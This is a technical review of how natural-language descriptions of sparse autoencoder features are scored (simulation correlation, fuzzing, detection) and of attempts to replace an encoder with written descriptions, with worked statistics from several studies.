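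SAE training does not use descriptions of the features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied the simulation test to SAE features of the small model Pythia-70M. On average the features scored higher than individual dimensions of the model's activation vectors, random directions and the directions found by two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one.

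The first five features in one of their dictionaries had scores from −0.11, for "actions performed by a subject or object", to 0.57. The highest-scoring description named the number 5 and added that personal names and some nouns activate the feature at low to moderate levels. None of the other four descriptions mentioned activation strength. This is only one case, but it shows that a description in words can include some information about activation values.

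### What a correlation ignores

The score is the Pearson correlation. If $a_i$ is the true value on token $i$, $\hat a_i$ is the predicted value, and a bar marks an average over all tokens in all the passages, then

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(\hat a_i-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat a_i-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

Two imaginary simulators show what this formula rewards:

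| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | |
| Simulator A | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 11 | 1.00 |
| Simulator B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.97 |

Simulator A is wrong on every token, by an average of 4, and predicts activity on three tokens where the feature is inactive. It still gets a perfect score, because each of its predictions is twice the true value plus 3. Subtracting the averages removes the 3, and dividing by the spread removes the factor of 2. Simulator B scores lower, even though it is right on four of the five tokens.

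R-squared, which compares the values themselves, would reverse the order, with simulator B scoring 0.92 and simulator A scoring −6.7. It is 1 minus the ratio of the simulator's total squared error to the total squared error from always guessing the mean.

Ignoring scale and offset is reasonable when comparing descriptions, because GPT-4 predicts values from 0 to 10 and a phrase like "legal terms" contains no information about the neuron's units. But a high correlation does not mean that the predicted values are right, and replacing the real activations in the model with them requires getting the scale and offset from somewhere else. Bills and colleagues tried such replacements on some neurons and measured how much GPT-2 XL's output changed. This test took a lot of compute, and they mostly used the correlation because the two measures seemed to agree reasonably well.

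### Descriptions as "all and only" claims

The correlation accounts for weak activations and false alarms. For this reason, *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) prefers it to the common practice of checking a description against a neuron's strongest examples, which measures only recall. However, false alarms can lower the correlation only if the test passages include text that causes them.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) looked for such text in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They sampled 300 neurons from the top 0.6%, the roughly 1,700 whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. They read each description as a claim that the neuron activates on all the words and phrases described, and only on those.

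To test whether the neuron activates on all strings that fit the description, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit and put each one in a sentence. To test whether it activates only on such strings, they searched a large body of text for strings that activated it and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered them. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and removed wrong and ambiguous ones.

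The neurons activated on 64% of the strings that fit their descriptions (precision), and the descriptions covered 50% of the strings that activated the neurons (sensitivity). The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero when the researchers paired neurons with descriptions at random.

Some neurons, oddly, did not activate on words that fit their descriptions. A neuron described as "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. A neuron for color words activated on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta", and one for four-digit years activated on "1959" but not on "2003".

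Huang and colleagues counted any value above zero as an activation, while OpenAI had claimed only to account for the strongest ones. With a higher threshold, the descriptions might have covered more than 50% of the activations, but the neurons would still have activated on at most 64% of the matching strings. The evidence of false alarms is therefore firmer than the 50% figure. OpenAI's Leo Gao had already noticed that the descriptions tended to be too broad.

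Such a description can score above 0.8 because of how OpenAI chose passages. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires on "2000" but not on "2001", with the description "year 2000 and 2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of five random passages does is about 0.5%. In nearly every test, the simulator would have no "2001" on which to wrongly predict activation, and the description could get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong. The correlation passes Oikarinen and colleagues' checks for detecting overly broad descriptions, but it can't detect them when the ten passages contain no counterexamples.

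### Finding the passage and finding the token

Because half of the ten passages are the neuron's strongest, a simulator can earn some credit just by telling them from the random ones. It need not know which token in a passage activates the neuron. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen separates the two skills with an exact formula:

$$r = \sqrt{(1-v)(1-\hat v)}\; r_{\text{within}} + \sqrt{v\hat v}\; r_{\text{between}}$$

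The first term comes from differences within passages, and $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation between the true and predicted values after subtracting each passage's mean true value from its true values and its mean prediction from its predictions. The second term comes from differences between passages, and $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the true and predicted passage means. The weights depend on $v$, the share of the variation in the true values that lies between passages, and on $\hat v$, the same share for the predictions.

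For example, if one passage has true values of 0, 0, 6 and 2 and another has four zeros, their means are 2 and 0. A quarter of the total variation is between the passages, so $v$ is 0.25. A simulator that predicts 1 for every token in the first passage and 0 for every token in the second gets a correlation of 0.5, although its predictions don't vary within either passage. A simulator that predicts 1 for the third token of each passage and 0 elsewhere gets 0.58, although its predictions are the same for both passages.

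Credit for recognizing the right passage can be legitimate, since a description like "legal terms" should help identify legal text. But a single score does not show how much of the credit comes from recognizing the passage.

Chen applied the formula to 400 neurons from OpenAI's published data. The correlation for GPT-4's simulated values averaged 0.160. Predicting each passage's true mean activation for all of its tokens would have scored 0.288. This method uses the true activations, which GPT-4 did not have, and its score is the highest possible for predictions that are the same for every token in a passage.

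A much cruder rule also did better than GPT-4. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five strongest passages first, and predicting 1 for every token in those five and 0 for every other token scored 0.227. This rule did better than GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. GPT-4 did not see the order of the passages, so it could not have used this shortcut.

GPT-4 still predicted some of the differences between tokens within a passage. Its average within-passage correlation was 0.143, which is low but positive, and it would not have been positive if GPT-4 had only recognized the passages.

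The split also changes how GPT-4 compares with a newer scorer, Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed options instead of writing text. For each token, Chen had Jev choose among ten levels, from no connection with the description to the strongest possible instance, and averaged the levels, weighted by the probabilities Jev gave them. Jev scored 0.197 on the same neurons, 0.037 more than GPT-4. Of that lead, 0.027 came from differences between passages and only 0.010 from differences within them. GPT-4 was slightly ahead on rank correlation, at 0.083 to Jev's 0.074, although chance could explain this. The GPT-4 predictions date from 2023, and Chen did not test a current model from a leading lab as a simulator on these neurons.

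### SAE features on ordinary text

In public examples of SAE features, a token's position can be another shortcut for predicting its activation. For many features of the small model GPT-2, Neuronpedia stores 17-token snippets cut so that the strongest activation falls in the middle. In a sample of 500 features, 91.3% of the activating snippets had their highest value on the middle (ninth) token. Predicting 1 for that token and 0 for all others gave an average correlation of 0.732 without using the text or the description. Jev, which used the descriptions, scored only 0.478 on similar snippets.

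Chen therefore cut new 64-token windows from web text for 49 features. Each feature had about ten windows, half with an activating token at a random position and half chosen at random. On these windows, the rule that picks the middle token scored 0.003. Chen then compared each feature's own description with a shuffled one from a different feature.

| Simulator | Real description | Shuffled description |
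|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, an open model | 0.194 | 0.019 |

The simulators did almost no better than chance when they had the wrong description, which is good evidence that the descriptions contain information about the values. Most of Jev's score, 0.285 of the 0.331, came from differences within the windows. Predicting each window's true mean would have scored 0.166 here. Jev scored higher, but the difference was not significant after Chen's correction for the number of tests.

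The scores are also far below what accurate predictions would give. The squared correlation is the share of the variation in activation values that the predictions can account for with the best choice of scale and offset. For a feature with a correlation of 0.331, this share is 11%.

It is hard to say whether the other 89% is due to the descriptions, the features or the simulators. The simulator must matter, because Jev scored 70% higher than Llama when both were given the same descriptions and windows. The way of asking also matters. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.057 lower on the 400 neurons when it rated one token at a time, as Jev does, than when it predicted all the values in a passage at once.

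Window length also affects the score. Chen cut windows of 17 or 64 tokens around the same activating tokens, placing each activating token either in the middle or at a random position. Jev scored about 0.08 higher on the short windows, and the position made almost no difference. A likely reason for the higher scores is that short windows have fewer tokens on which the feature is inactive and a simulator can wrongly predict activation, but Chen did not test this. A published simulation score is therefore difficult to interpret without knowing the window length and the simulator.

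### A rule that counts marks

Chen found a similar problem in fuzzing, where the scorer only has to judge whether marked tokens fit a description. The audit covered 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for the sample of 500 features. A typical run has 20 snippets that activate the feature and 5 that do not, and every snippet has some tokens marked.

In an activating snippet, the software marks each token whose value is at least 30% of the snippet's maximum. A silent snippet has no such tokens, so the software marks a fixed number of randomly chosen tokens instead. That number is the average count of active tokens in the activating snippets, rounded up. The count includes active tokens below the 30% threshold, which the software leaves unmarked in activating snippets, so silent snippets have more marks on average (3.6, compared with 1.9).

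A rule that accepts a snippet whenever its number of marks differs from the number on the silent snippets had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with an average of 0.838 for the language models that originally scored these runs. The rule uses neither the text nor the description, but it does require knowing in advance how many marks the silent snippets have.

Chen also tried a rule that doesn't use that information. It accepts every snippet with fewer marks than the highest count in the run. This rule scored 0.905, and on 500 new features it scored 0.902, against 0.844 for the language models. For Gemma 2 2B, only 27 runs were available, too few to show whether this second rule beats the language models.

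The evidence suggests that the language models, unlike the counting rule, were not relying on the number of marks. They did not reject activating snippets more often when these had as many marks as the non-activating ones. Chen then rebuilt the test so that both kinds of snippet had the same pattern of marks. The counting rule did no better than chance on this version, while the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, changed by only 0.001.

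The audit therefore shows that a score of 0.84 is weaker evidence for a description than it sounds, because a rule that doesn't use the description can get 0.97. It doesn't show that published rankings are wrong. Jev's scores for the 49 features on the stored snippets and on the new windows had a rank correlation of 0.732, and by a criterion Chen fixed in advance, the position shortcut did not reorder the features.

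The rankings are not confirmed either. Chen planted a position cue in real data to test whether the criterion would detect it, but the cue raised the scores while hardly changing their order, leaving nothing to detect. Chen also rescored two SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. In published results, the wider one had a fuzzing score 0.03 higher, but in this test the narrower one was slightly ahead both before and after Chen removed the difference in marks. The gap barely changed and could be due to chance in both cases.

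### Predicting a bin instead of a value

If exact values are too hard to predict, a scorer can predict something coarser. In some tests, the scorer predicts only the value on a passage's last token. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, replace exact values with bins. They wanted to detect AI-written text using only features with reliable descriptions, so that a person could check the reasons for each verdict.

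For each feature, the researchers took the highest activation in every document and sorted the active documents, from weakest to strongest, into bins with equal numbers of documents. Documents where the feature never fired went into a separate bin. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote a description of the feature from ten documents, then used it to predict the bins of 50 documents. The feature's score was the rank correlation between the predicted and true bins. One version of the detector kept only features that scored above 0.7.

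This is a more forgiving test, since the scorer makes one prediction per document and only the order matters. A scorer can even do well without predicting strength at all. Suppose the documents are spread evenly over the inactive bin and $k$ active bins, and the scorer perfectly separates active documents from inactive ones but treats all the active ones alike. Its rank correlation is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{3}{k+2}}$$

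This comes to 0.71 with four active bins, which would pass the filter, and 0.50 with ten. So whether a score of 0.7 implies any ability to predict strength depends on the number of bins. Reporting a second correlation for the active documents alone would show whether that ability exists.

Descriptions with higher bin scores seem to be more useful. Dugan and colleagues had Gemini rewrite documents to remove only what a given description mentioned, then compared the change in the detector's output with the feature's calculated importance. The correlation between the two rose by 0.02 to 0.11 in all six settings when they used only features above the 0.7 threshold.

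Like OpenAI's ten passages, however, the documents may lack the counterexamples needed to show that a description is too broad. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the data, the description "Tom" gets a perfect score. In an informal check, they had language models turn some of the descriptions into search patterns. About half the patterns matched their features almost perfectly, and the others were too broad to varying degrees.

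### Why one word can have many values

A description that names exactly the right words may still not determine how strongly a feature fires on them. The following argument is inferred from the encoder's formula, not from experiments.

A feature's value depends on the product of the activation vector and the feature's encoder direction, not on the words themselves. By the middle of a language model, the vector for a token contains information from all the text up to that point. Every part of the vector that isn't at right angles to the encoder direction contributes to the product. A dictionary has many more features than the vector has dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be at right angles to each other.

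Suppose a word contributes 3.2 to the product and the bias is −1.5, so the word alone gives a value of 1.7. In a context that adds 0.8, the value is 2.5, and in one that subtracts 0.5, it is 1.2. The word matches the description equally well in both contexts, but the feature fires about twice as strongly in the first. The bias increases this ratio, since the products before it is added, 4.0 and 2.7, differ by a factor of only about 1.5.

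A longer description could mention the contexts that matter, as long as they have something in common that words can express. If the variation comes from many small overlaps with unrelated directions, no short description will capture it, and the prediction error would not be due to the wording or the scorer. A direct test would place the same word in hundreds of contexts and measure how much the feature's activation value varies.

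Some features depend on nearby context. Cunningham and colleagues describe a feature that fires only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. Two other features cover apostrophes in particular contractions, one in those such as "we'll" and the other in those such as "don't". Given the description "apostrophes", a simulator would predict the same value for every apostrophe.

More distant context may matter less. Chen ran GPT-2 on Neuronpedia's 17-token snippets by themselves, adding the special token that marks the start of a text. For a typical feature, the resulting values had a correlation of 0.978 with the stored ones, which Neuronpedia presumably computed on longer texts. This suggests that losing the distant context barely changed the pattern of values within the snippets, although a correlation would not reveal whether all of a feature's values had changed by the same factor. Without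 the special token, the correlation fell to 0.082, because the first word of each snippet took on an abnormally large activation vector and most of the SAE's activity fell on that word.

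## Replacing an autoencoder's encoder with written descriptions

A simulation score tests one description at a time, but descriptions can also be tested together. If they were complete, a language model could use them to predict every feature's value on a token, and the SAE's encoder would be unnecessary. The decoder could turn the predicted values into an activation vector, and the model under study could continue its computation from that vector. Any damage to the model's output beyond what the SAE itself causes would come from errors in the predictions.

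Bricken and colleagues suggested this test in 2023. Their SAE preserved 79% of the improvement in next-token prediction that the layer they studied provides. That figure doesn't depend on the descriptions, because the encoder computes the activation values. Predicting those values from the descriptions instead would measure how much of the model people had explained in words.

The obstacle was cost, because the predictor has to judge every feature on every token. With 100,000 features, one text of 4,096 tokens requires about 410 million predictions. Bricken and colleagues estimated that these would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices, and a proper test would need many texts. Writing the descriptions is much cheaper because each one is written only once. In its 2024 post on the early pipeline, EleutherAI put the cost of interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300 with Llama 3.1 and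 $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the latter being about $570 per 100,000 features.

### Three easier tasks

EleutherAI took up the idea in a blog post, *Partially rewriting an LLM in natural language*. The post is undated, but it probably appeared between the pipeline paper of October 2024, which it refers to as the group's most recent work, and a paper on the full replacement in January 2025.

The experiment used an SAE for layer 11 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 131,000 features, of which around 50 are active on a given token. In preliminary tests, replacing the whole encoder almost completely destroyed Gemma's performance. To find out why, the researchers split the encoder's job into three tasks: finding the active features, rejecting the inactive ones, and predicting the active features' values.

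For the first two tasks, Llama 3.1 8B read a 32-token passage and a feature's description, and judged whether the feature was active on the last token. For each passage, it judged all the active features and 1,000 randomly chosen inactive ones. The table gives averages over more than 1,000 passages. AUC is the probability that the predictor rates a random active feature as more likely to be active than a random inactive one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

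| Predictor | Examples used to write the descriptions | Sensitivity | F1 score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Strongest only | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | Strongest only | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Whole activation range | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Whole activation range | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, also shown the detection score | Whole activation range | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.84 |
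| Llama 3.1 8B, also shown the fuzzing score | Whole activation range | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.84 |

Descriptions written from examples across the whole activation range found more of the active features than those written from the strongest examples. In their detection tests, Paulo and colleagues had also found that descriptions based on the strongest examples missed many of the weaker activations, though they were more specific and better at rejecting inactive passages. Descriptions based on the whole range covered more activations but were sometimes too broad to mean much.

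A predictor almost nine times as large raised sensitivity only from 0.42 to 0.44. This suggests that Llama 3.1 8B's reading ability was not the main problem, although a larger model of the same generation may share its weaknesses.

Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on the task significantly improved specificity but lowered sensitivity from 0.34 to 0.28, with both sensitivity figures based on descriptions from the strongest examples. EleutherAI partly blames the training data, in which inactive features far outnumber active ones, so a model can do well by usually answering no. The fine-tuned model called features active less often, but it was no worse at ranking the candidates, since the AUC rose slightly.

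The largest gain came from showing the predictor each description's fuzzing or detection score, which indicates how reliable the description is. EleutherAI reports that specificity was no lower than for the same model without the scores. But the AUC rose only from 0.82 to 0.84, and the F1 score rose less than one would expect if the number of false positives had stayed the same. Some of the gain may therefore come from the predictor labeling features as active more often.

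The scores may also have indicated how common each feature is. The features active on a given token are more likely to be common ones, while a random sample of inactive features contains many rare ones. If common features tend to have higher or lower scores, the predictor could use the scores to pick out active features without making better use of the descriptions. A useful control would be to give the predictor each feature's firing rate instead of its score.

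### Why a few strong features go a long way

Missing more than half of the active features does not necessarily ruin the model's output. In a separate test without descriptions, EleutherAI ran Gemma on 100 passages of 64 tokens, kept only some of the truly active features on each token, and compared the resulting next-token predictions with the original ones.

Keeping the strongest 20% of features was enough to bring the change in Gemma's predictions to the same order of magnitude as with the full SAE. When features were chosen at random, most of them were needed. Stronger features contribute more because the decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its value. Suppose ten active features have a value of 5, forty have a value of 1, and their directions are orthogonal unit vectors. The squared length of the sum is $10 \times 25 + 40 \times 1 = 290$. The ten strongest features account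 for 250 of this, or 86%, while ten random ones account for 20% on average.

Llama was also better at recognizing features with higher activation values, which is why EleutherAI thinks that finding less than half of the active features can be enough for coherent text. However, the result varied a lot between passages. Even when Llama found more than half of the active features, missing some of the strongest could push the divergence from Gemma's original predictions above 10 nats. At 10 nats, the tokens that Gemma originally expected are about 22,000 times less likely, on a geometric average.

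These tests also helped Llama a great deal by giving each active feature it identified its true activation value and leaving its false positives out of the reconstruction. Even the full SAE is a modest standard to match. EleutherAI cites an OpenAI result that inserting a 16-million-feature SAE into GPT-4 increased the model's loss as much as training it with 90% less compute would have.

### Thirteen thousand false alarms

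To replace the encoder, the predictor has to reject nearly all of the features in the dictionary on every token. The rarity problem from the single-feature example returns here, except that the count now runs over all features at one token. With 50 active features and a sensitivity of 40%, the predictor finds 20 of them. The number of false alarms depends on how well it rejects the other 131,000:

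| Specificity | Correct hits | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | about 13,100 | 0.15% |
| 99% | 20 | about 1,310 | 1.5% |
| 99.9% | 20 | about 131 | 13% |
| 99.99% | 20 | about 13 | 60% |

EleutherAI's descriptions had a specificity of about 90%, which puts them in the top row. The researchers estimate that a usable replacement would need 99.9% to 99.99%. Even at 99.9%, most of the features predicted to be active would be inactive.

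Raising the threshold for calling a feature active doesn't solve the problem. With a threshold of 50%, Llama would call about 9,000 features active, including 40% of the truly active ones. Only about 170 features were given a probability above 99.9%, and these included just 1% of the active ones. At least 120 of the 170 must be wrong, since only about 50 features are active, whereas a well-calibrated predictor would be wrong less than once in 1,000 such cases. With a threshold that left 50 features, usually none of them was active.

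This problem is hard to see in standard description scores. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports an average precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.64 in detection and fuzzing tests of features from Llama 3.2 1B. If half of the test items were activating, these figures imply a false alarm rate of about 11%. With 50 active features in a dictionary the size of Gemma's, the same rates would produce 32 hits and about 14,800 false alarms, which is a precision of 0.2%.

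Differences between tests may also explain why researchers disagree about whether descriptions are usually too broad or too narrow. Dugan and colleagues describe them as high in recall and low in precision, while the study of language-specific features found high precision and low recall, and attributed the low recall to descriptions that reflect only the strongest examples. The same description can show either pattern, depending on whether the test includes weak activations and how many items it has that don't activate the feature.

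### Near misses

Some false alarms probably come from features with almost the same description. In one of their dictionaries for the one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred features that mainly respond to the word "the" in different contexts. If the descriptions omit the contexts, all of them match every "the", although only a few of the features fire. Each description might pass a detection test with random counterexamples, but together they would produce around a hundred false alarms each time the word appears.

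Counting such mistakes may overstate the damage they do. Similar features tend to have similar decoder directions, so activating one instead of another changes the reconstructed vector only a little. EleutherAI therefore also gave partial credit for near misses by pairing the predicted features with the truly active ones and measuring the cosine similarity of the decoder directions in each pair. A feature paired with itself scores 1, and a pair of unrelated features scores close to 0.

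They chose the pairs using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest average similarity. Suppose that features A and B are active and the predictor chose C and D. Matching A with C (similarity 0.9) and B with D (0.1) gives an average of 0.5. Matching A with D (0.6) and B with C (0.8) gives 0.7, so the algorithm chooses the second pairing even though A and C are the most similar pair.

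Giving partial credit for features similar to the active ones did not change the conclusion. If Llama had mostly been choosing such features, the alignment would have been higher. But the test was unlikely to find many near misses, because Llama chose from only the active features and 1,000 random inactive ones, which are less than 1% of the dictionary. If an active feature for "the" had a hundred similar features, fewer than one of them would be among the candidates on average. A fairer test would include the nearest neighbors of each active feature.

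### Predicting the values of active features

For the third task, EleutherAI used only features known to be active. Given a feature's description, Llama predicted how strongly the feature activated on the last token, on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers compared these predictions with the actual activation value and with its quantile, meaning how high the value ranks among all of the feature's activations.

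| Descriptions | Correlation with activation value | Correlation with quantile |
|---|---|---|
| From the whole activation range | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| From the strongest examples | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| From the whole range, with fuzzing score | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| From the whole range, with detection score | 0.17 | 0.08 |

Higher predictions went with higher values on average, but the spread was so wide that EleutherAI considers reliable prediction impossible with these descriptions. A correlation of 0.21 means the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in activation values. Predictions of the quantile account for about 1% of its variation at best.

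These correlations are lower than typical simulation scores for SAE features, partly because much of a simulation score can come from distinguishing active tokens from inactive ones. Here every feature is active, so the correlations show how little the descriptions convey about activation strength.

The results for quantiles are probably lower because most activations are weak. A few very strong activations, which descriptions fit best, strongly affect the correlation with the value. Quantiles give equal weight to all parts of the distribution, so the predictor also has to tell weak activations from slightly stronger ones.

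Descriptions written from the strongest examples did best here, although they had been worse at finding active features. A narrow description fits strong activations more closely than weak ones, which gives the predictor some basis for grading them, while a broad description fits both about equally well. Broadening a description can therefore improve sensitivity but make the values harder to predict. Adding a short note on which cases activate the feature strongly and which weakly might avoid this conflict, but EleutherAI did not try it.

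### The full replacement in a smaller model

In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose removed most of this help and replaced the whole encoder. They used the much smaller Pythia-160M and, instead of an SAE, a transcoder, which predicts the output of one of the model's feedforward blocks from the block's input. The transcoder had 32,768 features, with 32 active on each token.

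Llama 3 8B predicted a value for every feature on the last token of each of 10,000 passages. This took 327 million predictions, somewhat fewer than the number Bricken and colleagues had calculated for one 4,096-token text with 100,000 features. The researchers kept the 32 highest predicted values on each token, set the others to zero, and had Pythia continue its computation from the resulting vector.

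Llama's raw predictions were far too high. Average specificity was only about 80%, so Llama wrongly predicted that about 6,500 features were active when 32 were. With these predictions, Pythia predicted text about as badly as a barely trained model.

To correct this, Paulo and Belrose used quantile normalization. For each feature, they replaced Llama's predictions with true activation values of the same rank, which gave them roughly the same distribution as the true values. The average feature fires on about one token in a thousand, so only about ten of its 10,000 predictions stay above zero. At a specificity of 80%, there are about 2,000 false positives, and a true positive has to rank above almost all of them to be among those ten. The correction therefore removes most of the false positives but also many true positives.

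With the correction, Pythia's loss was similar to that of a version trained on only 10–15% of the data. Setting the block's entire output to zero had about the same effect, so a predictor that ignored the descriptions and predicted that every feature was inactive would have done almost as well. An SAE trained on the main activation vector at the same layer gave similar results over 1,000 passages.

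The comparison with zero is weaker evidence against the descriptions than it seems, because even perfect predictions could only have moved the result from 10–15% of the training data to 25%. With its real encoder, the transcoder increased Pythia's loss to that of a version trained on 25% of the data. Testing a block that matters more to the model's output, or using a more accurate transcoder, would make it easier to tell mediocre descriptions from useless ones.

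Paulo and Belrose also replaced only some of the features and kept the encoder's values for the rest. Replacing the features with the best detection scores did less damage than replacing random ones, which was worse than setting the output to zero. Features with higher detection and fuzzing scores also had higher sensitivity and specificity in the replacement task. The scores are therefore useful for ranking descriptions, but a good score doesn't mean that a description is accurate enough to replace the encoder.

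The result depended on which distribution the correction used. When the researchers used the true distribution of values on the test passages instead of the distribution over 10 million other tokens, the rewritten model did better than it did with the output set to zero. They expect that the ordinary correction would do as well with 100,000 passages, but lacked the resources to check. Both versions use information that the descriptions lack about how often and how strongly each feature fires. This information is just two short lists of numbers per dictionary, so a practical replacement could supply it along with the descriptions.

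### Is the problem the words?

Paulo and Belrose mainly blame descriptions that are not specific enough. They suggest showing the explainer pairs of very similar features so that it has to describe how they differ. This would directly address the hundred features for "the".

Later work by Paulo and Belrose offers some support for the view that the written descriptions are the problem. In the odd-one-out test, they themselves picked the right passage 64% of the time on average, compared with 20% by chance, so people can often recognize what a feature's activating passages have in common. But they might still judge far too many of the 131,000 features to be active on a given token, so the test does not show that better descriptions would be enough. In the same paper, Paulo and Belrose call the results of the replacement "mostly negative" and question whether an understandable feature must have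 a meaning that fits in a short phrase. Giving the predictor a few activating passages instead of a description could test this.

The experiments used 2024 models as predictors, one-sentence descriptions, and one layer at a time. No one appears to have published a repetition with a stronger predictor. A current model would probably do better at all three tasks, but at a sensitivity of 40%, it would have to reduce the false alarm rate from 10% to about 0.015% just to have as many hits as false alarms. If a description fits contexts where the feature doesn't fire just as well as contexts where it does, even a stronger model can't use the description to tell them apart.

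In the closest later work, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) do not use a dictionary. They start with two copies of the model under study. One copy writes a few short paragraphs about a single activation vector, and the other turns the text back into a vector. The researchers train both copies together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. The reconstructions explained 60–80% of the variance in the activation vectors, up from 30–40% before this joint training.

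This shows that text can carry most of the information in an activation vector. However, the writer produces new text for every vector, and the reader learns to decode it. Llama had neither advantage when it worked from one fixed sentence per feature. The new method also needs only one text per token instead of 131,000 predictions, but Bazzani and Mossing (2026) still think it takes too much compute to apply to every token of a long transcript (*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*).

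Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee an accurate description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions can contain false claims, such as naming a particular king when the passage refers only to his dynasty. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the reconstructed vector comes from a model reading a prompt that contains the description, and that the model's state then differs from the one being described.

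Bazzani and Mossing trained such autoencoders on Qwen3-8B. As training went on, reconstruction kept improving, but their tests showed that the texts became less informative about when a book was written and about the technique behind the answer to a math problem. They note that repeating the original passage word for word would also allow good reconstruction. Adding a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones made the texts more accurate when used only in a short final phase of training, but made them vague when used throughout.

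An advantage of using an ordinary language model as the predictor, as EleutherAI did, is that it could not have developed a private code with the model that wrote the descriptions. If the replacement had worked, the most likely reason would therefore have been that the descriptions were right.

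## Whether scores survive a change of text, sample or model

In the Pythia-160M experiment, replacing the features with the best detection scores did less damage than replacing random ones. Selecting features by score only makes sense if they would get similar scores with other passages or another explainer. It also depends on whether features of a model that has learned nothing can also get high scores.

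### Changing one thing at a time

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measures how far scores move when one part of the procedure changes. The researchers used SAEs for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, and scored between 100 and 267 features in each condition. Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, they used purity, a score from Puri and colleagues that is high when the passages that clearly express the described concept are also the ones that activate the feature most. They varied four things:

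- the text, which was the mixed web text used to train the SAEs, a second collection of web text, Wikipedia or computer code
- the sample, with five random draws of 10 passages from each feature's 100 strongest
- the explainer, either Google's Gemini Flash or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each description

Gemini Flash did all the scoring. The researchers summarized the results with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

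$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between features}}{\text{variance between features} + \text{variance within a feature}}$$

A value of 1 means that every feature keeps its score when the condition changes, and a value of 0 means that a feature's score in one condition gives no information about its score in another. Estimates can fall slightly below zero. Each cell gives the value for Pythia-160M first, then the value for Apertus-8B.

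| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Sample | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Simulation scores depended almost entirely on which passages the researchers drew, and hardly at all on the wording of the description. One Pythia feature got nearly the same description from all five samples, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but its simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

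The scores may be slightly less robust to wording than they appear, because Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases for Pythia, the ICC was 0.80 for simulation and 0.87 for detection, so the result mostly holds.

The average simulation score for Pythia, though, was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. With 239 features, averages over independent samples should differ by only a few hundredths. The five draws, ranked by average score, also come in the same order for both language models. Something must have shifted the scores of all the features together. The software may have used the same random seed for every feature, and so picked the same ranks from each feature's top 100 in the same order. Gemini Flash gave one value per passage in this version of simulation. If it also tended to rate earlier passages higher, that would have raised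 scores in some draws and lowered them in others.

This common shift counts as variation within a feature, so it lowers the ICC. But judging from the published averages and spreads, removing it would raise the ICC for simulation on Pythia only to about 0.1, so the scores would still be very unreliable.

### Steady averages and shuffled rankings

Average detection scores are much more stable than those of individual features. On Pythia, the average stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 in all five draws, but the ten best features in one draw shared, on average, fewer than one feature with the ten best in another. If one feature drops from 0.65 to 0.55 and another rises from 0.55 to 0.65, the average stays the same, and over a few hundred features such changes largely cancel out.

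Scores can have a low ICC even when their absolute noise is small. Detection scores were quite consistent in these draws but barely distinguished between features. Their standard deviation was only 0.05 to 0.06, and in the published examples they move in steps of 0.05, so a feature can overtake many others by gaining a single step. The algebra feature scored exactly 0.65 in every draw.

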